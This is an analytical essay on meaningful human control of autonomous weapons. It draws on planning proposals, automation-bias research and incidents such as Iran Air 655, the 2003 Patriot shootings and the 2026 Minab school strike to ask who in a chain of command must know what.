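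Nobody can supervise a buried landmine, and the fences and warning signs that armies used instead did not protect civilians well enough. Limits on a weapon can also fail without supervision. A user might restrict a weapon to one bridge, but the bridge could stop being a military objective while the weapon is active. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. The ICRC says the duty to take precautions may sometimes require an attacker with two autonomous weapons to choose the one that an operator can stop quickly.

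The experts SIPRI and the ICRC brought together in Stockholm in 2019 disagreed about whether such controls are permanent. Some, like Jensen, thought the only limit on autonomy was technical, while others thought the law reserves these judgements for people. But both groups accepted all three means of control as a minimum.

Better technology can relieve users of some work. If a weapon can reliably tell an ambulance from an army truck, its user no longer needs to know every ambulance route, but still needs to know about the conflict and the plan.

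### Involvement by planning

If operators make their judgements before activating a weapon, planning might provide all the cognitive involvement an attack needs. Devitt's advance control directives are the most developed proposal of this kind. Devitt intends them for systems that act too fast or too slowly for an operator to follow, and for large groups of systems that act at the same time.

A directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what data the system must keep for later review. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They could rehearse with corrupted sensor data and delayed messages, since commanders would have to cope with both in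 a real battle.

How the commander arrives at the directive matters as much as its contents. In medicine, a patient's directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it with experts over a long period than if it followed a single conversation. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision, and so cannot be morally responsible for the result. This standard requires the commander to think a great deal beforehand, even if they are asleep when the weapon strikes. Devitt claims only that an autonomous weapon whose use is justified ought to have a directive, not that the use of any particular weapon is justified.

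Hepworth and colleagues take the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt but use it differently. Devitt's commander approves well-defined actions for a range of scenarios, whereas theirs uses mission command, stating a purpose and letting the machine work out how to achieve it. They argue that constant human control wastes an autonomous system's speed and depends on radio links that an enemy will try to cut.

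They illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send a helicopter, so the commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report if the risk of detection rises or if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down by itself, because the delay is only 2–3%.

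This commander is closely involved before departure and hardly at all afterwards. The story shows how a person can think about limits and priorities without choosing every turn. It is less reassuring as a model for weapons. Hepworth and colleagues want to shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences that reflect the commander's legal and ethical duties, rather than predict everything it will do, which they think may be impossible. Under the ICRC's standard, a user must not activate a weapon whose effects they cannot sufficiently predict. The two positions are compatible only if the constraints are tight enough to make the effects predictable even though the machine's individual choices are not.

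### When the plan goes wrong

An obvious objection is that no plan can foresee how a battlefield will change, and Devitt supplies much of the evidence for it. Much medical research has found that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because end-of-life decisions change rapidly with the patient's condition. The Prussian general Moltke wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. In the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led British troops to disaster at Goose Green.

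Amoroso and Tamburrini object more narrowly that planning, which works when the target is known and its position mapped, helps little with targets that the weapon finds as it searches. If a loitering munition attacks such targets among civilians, the state still has a duty of care towards those civilians, but its soldiers can no longer influence what happens.

Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to functions for which planning is possible. An autonomous system also will not revise its authorised task. This makes it more dependable than a human subordinate when the plan is good, but more dangerous when the plan is bad, because it will not abandon the plan as soldiers could at Goose Green. Devitt's case for planning is therefore much stronger for narrow tasks, such as defending a ship against missiles, than for a search among villages.

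Another reply is that a plan need not foresee every change if the weapon can detect that conditions no longer match the plan. Under Devitt's scheme, the system would compare its sensor readings with the baseline in its directive. In the smaller search above, the planners expect about ten similar civilian trucks an hour. They could program the munitions to stop attacking if the count exceeds twenty an hour. If families fleeing through the valley pushed the count above that limit, the munitions would stop, even though nobody had predicted the flight and no software had identified its cause.

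The planners also have to decide what the weapon should do when it reaches such a limit and cannot contact anyone. In the rescue story, a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7% to the journey, more than the commander allowed. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander later approves. For an ambulance, that is probably the right choice, because waiting could kill the patient. A weapon that exceeded its limits might kill people the commander had meant to protect, which later approval could not undo. A weapon that cannot make contact should therefore hold fire outside its limits, even if it may continue to attack within them.

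Sensors cannot detect a change such as a ceasefire, so a person who hears of it needs a link to the weapon. Without one, the user has to set the weapon to switch itself off before such news is likely to arrive.

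## Whether people stay involved when they supervise machines

An operator supervising an autonomous weapon can correct a bad forecast only by noticing that something is wrong and stopping the weapon in time. Research on cockpits, control rooms and hospitals suggests that people often fail to do this. Few of the studies involve soldiers, and most of the recent ones test how people respond to advice from software. Responding to advice is a related but easier task because it gives people a decision to make, while an operator supervising a weapon may have nothing to do for hours.

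### Cadets identifying aircraft

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a May 2025 experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers showed 236 cadets pictures of partly hidden aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers.

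The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They came from a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment on that sample in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

People could check the advice by eye on the easier pictures. When the AI was wrong about one of these, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The description of the testing made little difference to the public.

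Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure includes people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. It is therefore a poor measure of distrust and doesn't show that distrust is a bigger problem than overtrust.

The result on wrong advice is encouraging, but the setting was very unlike a battle. The cadets spent about 12 minutes on an online survey, and nothing depended on their answers. They were also better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice rounds while the public scored 52%, little better than guessing, so the experiment does not show that military training caused the difference. It also measured only one kind of mistake, following bad advice. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon is more likely to make the mistake of doing nothing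 because the machine gives no warning.

The larger survey found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more likely to rely on AI too much, although the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

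### Wrong advice to amateurs and experts

Laypeople can follow bad advice even when the choice is whether to kill. In the two simulations in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then gave them random advice. The advice reduced their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change their answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, so they were somewhat more resistant to bad advice to kill than to bad advice to hold fire.

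Experts do better, but by less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

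| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong, although they were doing their ordinary work and were not in combat. They might have been more careful with real patients, and the product was fictitious. Still, the experiment suggests that ten good suggestions can be enough to make experts doubt their own reading of an image.

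### Vigilance, bias and lost skills

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Within about half an hour, they began to miss noticeably more of the double steps. An operator who spends six hours watching a munition circle an empty valley has much the same task.

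Tiredness affects judgement as well as attention. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which software pointed out possible targets to people trying to detect undersea threats. The software did not improve performance when participants were alert, but their detection with it did not get worse as they tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator may feel no need to ask for a second opinion.

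Automation bias, by contrast, arises because checking takes effort and a machine's good record makes that effort seem unnecessary. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

People also lose skills they do not use. Someone who has watched an automatic system for years may no longer be good at doing its job by hand, but will have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job is hardest. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues raised this concern about airline pilots in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. An air-defence operator may similarly lose the habit of questioning a radar track.

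Endsley, who devised the three levels of situation awareness, combined these findings in 2017 into what she called the automation conundrum. The more reliable and capable an automatic system is, the less likely its supervisor is to know what is happening and be able to take over.

A more reliable weapon can make civilians safer even if its operator pays less attention. Suppose a weapon misidentifies one object in 100 and its operator catches 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 objects, the weapon misidentifies ten, and two of those errors get through. If engineers then reduce the error rate to one in 1,000, and the operator relaxes and catches only 20%, an average of 0.8 errors get through.

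A good safety record in one place may not carry over to another, because a relaxed operator can miss more errors than an alert one when conditions change. In this invented example, if the enemy starts using a new kind of truck and the error rate goes back up to one in 100, the relaxed operator will let eight errors through where the alert one let through two.

### Eighteen experiments on automation

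*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects the people who use it. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as a machine takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

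More automation improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload. But it made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the machine chose actions as well as analysing information.

Software that only marks vehicles on a map is on the safer side of that boundary. It crosses the boundary if it recommends which vehicle to strike, even if a person must approve the strike. An autonomous weapon is well past the boundary, since it both chooses and carries out the action.

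Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. The evidence on partly automated cars is also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, while others found about the same mental workload as in manual driving. A warship's operations room is more complex than a laboratory task or a car. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to expect that supervisors of weapons will lose awareness, but it cannot be used to predict how much.

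### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. The plane, Iran Air Flight 655 to Dubai, was 27 minutes late. A sailor in the dim operations room checked the airline timetables but did not find the flight. Another operator picked up a military transponder signal, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner.

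American intelligence had warned that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and the crew soon began calling the airliner an F-14. They reported that it was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing. They got no answer to their radio warnings. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

Writers on automation draw opposite lessons from this case. Puscas blames too much trust in the ship's Aegis system, whereas Kahn and colleagues blame too little, because Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation better supports Kahn and colleagues. It found that Aegis had recorded the civilian transponder code and the climb correctly, and that the crew, under stress, had probably distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.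 But Puscas is right that the display was poor. The large screens did not show altitude, and a smaller one showed it only as a number, so operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

The captain needed to know that a late airliner was due on that route and that the aircraft was climbing. The ship's computer had recorded the climb. Civilian air-traffic controllers knew about the late airliner, but American warships in the Gulf could not listen to the ordinary frequencies on which those controllers spoke to airliners. The crew needed context about the conflict from outside the ship and a clearer view of what their machine had already recorded, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped.

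### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the Patriot shootings, by contrast, the operators believed the machines' incorrect classifications. On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's crew thought a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

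In findings published in 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence said the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. Much of their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery was working alone and lacked the wider picture of what was in the air.

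Ten days later, Patriot radars showed an Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a command post ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. It shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot.

The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked knowledge of the conflict. Anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force was not flying. A crew that knew this, and knew that friendly aircraft were returning by that route, would have had a reason to doubt the label on the screen. In the F/A-18 case, people lacked knowledge of the weapon. They did not realise that the radars were producing a false track or that "ready" would mean "fire".

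An organisation's training and rules can also create automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Patriot and Aegis to show how this happens. It finds that organisations can reduce the bias, but that accidents still happen, especially when people are under stress.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

Decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, but they raise a similar problem because their software supplies much of the operator's information about the conflict. In Gaza, Israel has used the Gospel system mainly to recommend buildings as targets, and the Lavender system to recommend people.

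In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

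The Israeli military gave a different account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without records of the reviews, which Israel has not published.

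What reviewers check matters as much as how long they take. If the officers described the check accurately, confirming that the target was male could catch the software confusing a man with a woman, but not one man with another, even if reviewers spent 20 minutes on it.

### The school in Minab

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that when the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, it used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

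A thousand strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams worked at once and many of the targets had probably been on American lists for years. No official source has published approval times. Admiral Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans always make the final decision and that AI can reduce work that took hours or even days to seconds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This describes the speed of the process but doesn't show how carefully anyone checks it.

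On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to the United States. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes that conclusion. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

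News reports broadly agree on how the school became a target. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed new entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building a military target, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

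The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a software tool not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

Reports differ on Maven's role. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who said that the error came from human intelligence work and that AI would probably not have made it, since even an internet search turned up the school. Just Security likewise reported that officials thought an AI error unlikely. But in October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the school among its recommended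 targets for the first day and that some military staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

Both accounts can be true. People failed to update a record years before the war, and the software may then have quickly passed the error on to people who trusted the result. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate each step. Analysts did not manage to update all the target information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone ordered an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

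Another possible safeguard, the Pentagon's work to prevent civilian harm, had nearly ended. Under a programme that began in 2022, planners were supposed to map the civilian presence around targets in real time, but the administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at the command running the war shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike. By late October the Pentagon still had not published its investigation, so most of this rests on unnamed sources.

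### Why doubt needs a second source

A reviewer who relies on the same information as the machine cannot catch the mistakes that information causes. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and three people review each one. If the reviewers use separate sources and each misses one error in ten, the chance that all three miss a given error is one in 1,000, so probably none of the 20 gets through. If all three consult the outdated record that caused the software's errors, all 20 get through, and a fourth reviewer consulting the same record would not help. Several reviews of the building in Minab failed in much this way.

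Supervisors of autonomous weapons can have the same problem. An operator watching a loitering munition's video may see a box labelled "military truck" around a vehicle. The operator can look at the picture, but it comes from the same sensor that the software used. To doubt the label, the operator has to know something else, for instance that enemy forces left the valley last week or that a farming cooperative is moving its harvest today. That knowledge has to come from outside the weapon, and usually before the box appears, because there may be no time to look for it afterwards.

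People may not regain independent judgement when the machine is taken away either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with the help of an AI that made systematic errors. When they later worked without it, they kept making the same errors and extended them to ambiguous images. An operator who has learned from the weapon's software what a typical enemy truck looks like may therefore be poor at catching the software's mistakes.

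The Pentagon has responded to Minab partly by adding more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and analysts get more publicly available information about civilian activity. Officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. It still cannot correct the official databases.

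These changes are sensible because public information about a school is independent of a military record that lists no school there. Current AI models can also search far more of this information than a team of analysts can. But better software has not reliably protected civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia during early trials of military AI and found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm. The new check will also create a new form of automation bias if staff come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a building is military.

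### Schwarz's doubt about meaningful control

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that meaningful human control over autonomous weapons is possible. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), she questions the assumption that an operator can judge the system from the outside. The screen determines what operators see, the software's categories reduce people to data points, and the pace leaves little time to hesitate. In her view, working this way weakens operators' sense that they are moral agents who could decide otherwise. If so, adding a person to the system may only make it appear to be under human control.

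Puscas, in a study for UNIDIR, is more hopeful and treats the operator's involvement as something that interfaces and training can sustain. Kahn and colleagues also conclude from the West Point results that education can reduce biases that many researchers have considered innate.

Schwarz's argument is most convincing for people who work at the machine's pace and see the war only through its categories, such as a reviewer who approves a name every 20 seconds. It is weaker for a commander who spends an afternoon deciding where a weapon may go and can consult maps, local reports and a lawyer. The experiments also show that people differ considerably in how far they follow a machine, so their reliance on it depends at least partly on training and circumstances.

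Her conclusion leaves open what to do about autonomous weapons. Someone who accepts it might want to ban them because nobody can control them properly. Heller, who thinks soldiers without such machines also judge badly, would instead give up the demand for human control.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer takes little effort and has some experimental support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong. Its errors harmed their judgments more when they saw its assessment before making their own. The first experiment used 150 Spanish laypeople, so the size of the effect may differ for soldiers. The method suits target recommendations, since reviewers could write down what they think a building is before opening the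 software's assessment. It would not work for a gun that fires within seconds, but the user of a slower weapon could record beforehand what they expect it to find, and treat any surprise as a reason to stop it.

Another remedy is to give operators something to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1996 that people who briefly went back to doing a task by hand were better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. Airports similarly insert pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images so that screeners occasionally find one. Military crews could practise this way in simulators. But a false target on a live weapon's display might cause a real strike, and operators cannot take over a task by hand if it is too fast for people.

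Better displays help if they make people check the software's output. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about that output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust worse, particularly among people who know little about AI. A screen showing the aircraft's altitude as a rising line would have helped the captain of the Vincennes more than a paragraph explaining how Aegis classifies aircraft.

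Telling operators how a system tends to err seems to help less than expected. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched sonar images for mines with software that raised either many or few false alarms. Those who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the software more and relied on it more consistently, but they were no better at telling mines from harmless objects. The rate is useful for planning a mission, but an operator cannot use it to identify which alarms are false.

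The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, and experienced radiologists resisted it better than beginners, but neither study randomly assigned people to training. The Patriot case shows that training can do harm if it teaches crews to fire quickly and trust the system. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. To teach them that, an army has to give them practice with plausible but wrong recommendations, and must not punish them for the delays their questions cause.

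No experiment has measured how many lives independent civilian-harm specialists save. The case for them rests on the value of checking separate sources and on incidents such as Minab, where a check of public information would probably have revealed the school. Using these specialists is also one of the few remedies that do not depend on a tired operator staying alert, since they work before the strike and look for different things than the operator does.

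In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton propose avoiding the supervisor's problem by holding back automation in dangerous work until it can take over the whole task, because the worst arrangement is a machine that does nearly everything and a person who must step in when it fails. Applied to weapons, this "cliff-edge" principle would allow a ship's gun to run automatically against incoming missiles, as long as people have kept other aircraft away. It would not allow a munition to search a populated valley while an operator merely watches, because the task requires knowing about truces, harvests and evacuations that the munition cannot detect. The operator would have to choose each target, which would give them a reason to keep paying attention.

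## Who in the chain of command must know what

In an army, knowledge of such things as truces, harvests and the enemy's plans is spread across several people. Intelligence staff follow the enemy, weapons specialists know what a warhead does to a house, lawyers know the rules, the commander knows the purpose of the attack, and the operator sees what is on the screen. A requirement that "the user" must know all this could mean that one person has to know it, or only that these people must know it between them. Armies already have a procedure for dividing this knowledge.

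### Six steps of targeting

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose targets and match weapons to them. Cherry and Johnson, who taught international law at the US Naval War College, describe the American version, which has six steps:

1. Aims: the commander states the purpose of the operation and the result it should achieve, under direction from the president and the secretary of defense. The rules of engagement, which also take shape here, can limit an autonomous weapon's targets, range, flying time and munitions.
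2. Target development: staff look for targets whose loss would serve those aims and check that each is a lawful military objective. Some go on a restricted list, which sets conditions on any attack.
3. Choice of weapon: specialists compare the available weapons and estimate the civilian harm each would cause. They have to redo the estimate if conditions change.
4. Commander's decision: the commander approves, changes or rejects each attack after weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.
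5. Execution: the unit that has the weapon plans the details, checks that the earlier decisions still hold, and attacks.
6. Assessment: staff find out what the attack did and whether it helped the operation.

The steps overlap and repeat until the operation ends. The commander has most of the knowledge at step 4, namely the aims, the information about the target and the estimate of harm. According to Cherry and Johnson, the approval is valid only if the attack is still proportionate when it takes place, so somebody at step 5 has to notice if it no longer is.

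In deliberate targeting, planners prepare attacks in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during the operation. If a patrol aircraft finds an unexpected truck, people hurry through steps 2 to 4 again. They check that the truck is a lawful target, choose a weapon, estimate the harm and ask a commander for approval. An autonomous weapon that finds the same truck compares it with a target profile and fires.

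Cherry and Johnson think a weapon could do some or all of the checks itself if it were properly designed, tested and certified, and complied with the law. Otherwise people have to do the checks before activation, for a type of truck rather than a particular one. They conclude that the targeting process, together with existing law and policy, gives commanders enough control over autonomous weapons. This conclusion is more convincing for a bridge, which staff can study for weeks, than for a truck that nobody has seen yet.

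### Ekelhof's F-16 pilot

Merel Ekelhof studied targeting partly through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons*, an article on the ICRC's blog, she argues that control over an attack is spread across the whole targeting process. Anyone who looks for it only in the operator will often not find it, even with an ordinary bomb.

Her example is an F-16 pilot, also cited by Jensen, who cannot see the target through cloud. Before take-off, the pilot gets a description of the target, its coordinates, the expected civilian harm, the recommended bombs, the aiming points and the weather forecast. The pilot then mostly has to fly within range and press a switch when the bomb's computer prompts it. Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already approved the target.

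People could disagree about whether pressing the switch is meaningful control, because the pilot judges nothing at that moment but expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks this is probably the wrong question, and would instead ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

Ekelhof's example is strong evidence against requiring every operator to make every judgement, since routine air strikes would break that rule. But it doesn't show that spreading control among several people is always enough. She reports that pilots on dynamic missions get only the information they need to attack effectively, and may not know what type of target they are hitting or why. This is a description of military practice, and military practice can be bad. Moreover, in both kinds of mission, someone has picked the particular target before the bomb falls.

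### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Netherlands turned a similar idea into policy. Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on foreign affairs and one on international law, produced *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015). They wanted to judge human control over the entire targeting process, which they called the "wider loop", rather than only over the narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets. They defined an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can stop after launch, so people had to exercise all their control before launch.

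The Dutch cabinet replied in March 2016 that people are in the wider loop because they program the targets' features and decide whether to use the weapon, according to the government's official publications (Officiële bekendmakingen).

Under this position, whoever deploys the weapon must still know whether civilians are in the area, how reliable the weapon is in that setting and what it might do there. Like Roff and Moyes, the Dutch advisers did not regard merely pressing a button as meaningful control. They thought autonomous weapons require more detailed knowledge than other weapons, because the commander cannot follow each attack as closely. But users may rely on information that other people have collected, just as a pilot relies on instruments when firing at an aircraft out of sight.

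Experience in Afghanistan supports making some decisions earlier. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused there resulted from misidentification. From 2009 the international force planned more. It studied normal civilian life in an area, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and air strikes less often. It caused fewer civilian casualties after these changes, with no apparent harm to its missions. CNA thinks a key reason was that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure. But the force changed several things at once, and its soldiers could still look before they fired.

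Nobody gets that last look when a weapon searches for targets on its own, so Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the wider loop too permissive. The conditions that justified activating the weapon may have changed by the time it finds a target, especially since the enemy is trying to surprise the attacker. They cite Estonia and Finland, which told other states that the most critical point is the final interaction between a person and the weapon before the weapon applies force. They also cite the ICRC, which concluded in 2019 that the idea of a wider loop does not adequately capture the human control that IHL requires. According to the Officiële bekendmakingen, the party GroenLinks also objected in the Dutch parliament to the government settling for control in the wider loop.

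The advisers later moved closer to their critics' position. In *Autonomous weapon systems: The importance of regulation and investment* (2021), they urged the government to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which learn their own rules and attack without human involvement or any possibility of intervention. For other highly autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on time and area, and they wanted operators to be able to watch remotely and intervene, especially if the weapon might kill people.

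The advisers still valued planning, however. They held that control should never rest with a single person, and that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier people should exercise control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, want a person involved closer to the strike if the weapon loiters or learns. Both can be right. A weapon that searches for targets needs better planning because people can correct less afterwards, and it needs somebody watching because the plan goes out of date.

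### When each person knows only a part

As with the warship and the ferry, dividing knowledge works only if somebody combines the parts. CNA describes an attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010 in which nobody did. An American special forces team on the ground had intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. A Predator drone followed two SUVs, later joined by a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. Image analysts at another site watched the video and told the drone's crew that children were present. The analysts could not talk to the team directly, and the team never learned of their report.

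Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, which had by then moved about 12 km away from the team. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties. The analysts, who had no say in the attack, knew the most important fact, but the decision-makers did not. A direct line to the ground might have solved this problem, whereas adding more analysts would not have.

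Information can be lost at every handover. If people pass on a warning correctly nine times in ten, a warning that needs three handovers arrives intact only 73% of the time.

The Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 also didn't know that an early-warning aircraft had tracked the fighter and reported it as friendly. The battery was tracking it as an unknown aircraft, and nobody connected the two tracks. CNA lists several earlier opportunities to prevent the shooting. Planners could have set up corridors for friendly aircraft returning to base, and the battery could have consulted a higher headquarters, which might have had more information.

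Poor communication can outweigh the advantages of a better weapon. In one period of the war in Afghanistan, the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. CNA attributes this to how forces used the drones, including a complicated command structure and information that stayed in separate channels. It sensibly concludes that diplomats should look at the whole targeting process and not only at who fires the weapon. But the same cases show that involving more people in an attack does not by itself give anyone control over it.

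At least one person must know all the decisive facts about an attack, especially to judge proportionality, which requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. If only a planner knows how many civilians an attack may kill and only a general knows what it would achieve, neither can tell whether the harm is excessive. An army can divide the work of finding facts among many people, as long as one person receives all the decisive ones. In the six steps, that person is the commander. Once an autonomous weapon is active, there may be no such person. The commander may be busy with other attacks, and the operator who sees the road filling with cars may not know what the attack would achieve.

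### A convoy at a canal bridge

UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) contains fictional scenarios for working through such problems. Twenty-nine are set in a war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and others in Alpha's war with an armed group. They cover fighting on land, at sea and in the air. Every scenario comes with questions, including what the commander needs to know before deploying an autonomous weapon. The compendium leaves the legal conclusions to readers.

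In one land scenario, Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy at night, before it reaches a distribution point for troops around the city of Beta Prime. The convoy has two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries special munitions or parts for air defences, but Alpha does not know which. Civilians use the same narrow road. The best place to attack is near a canal bridge, because the road beyond it enters a more populated area. Cloud will make the sensors less reliable within the hour. Alpha's forces may attack only vehicles they have positively identified as military.

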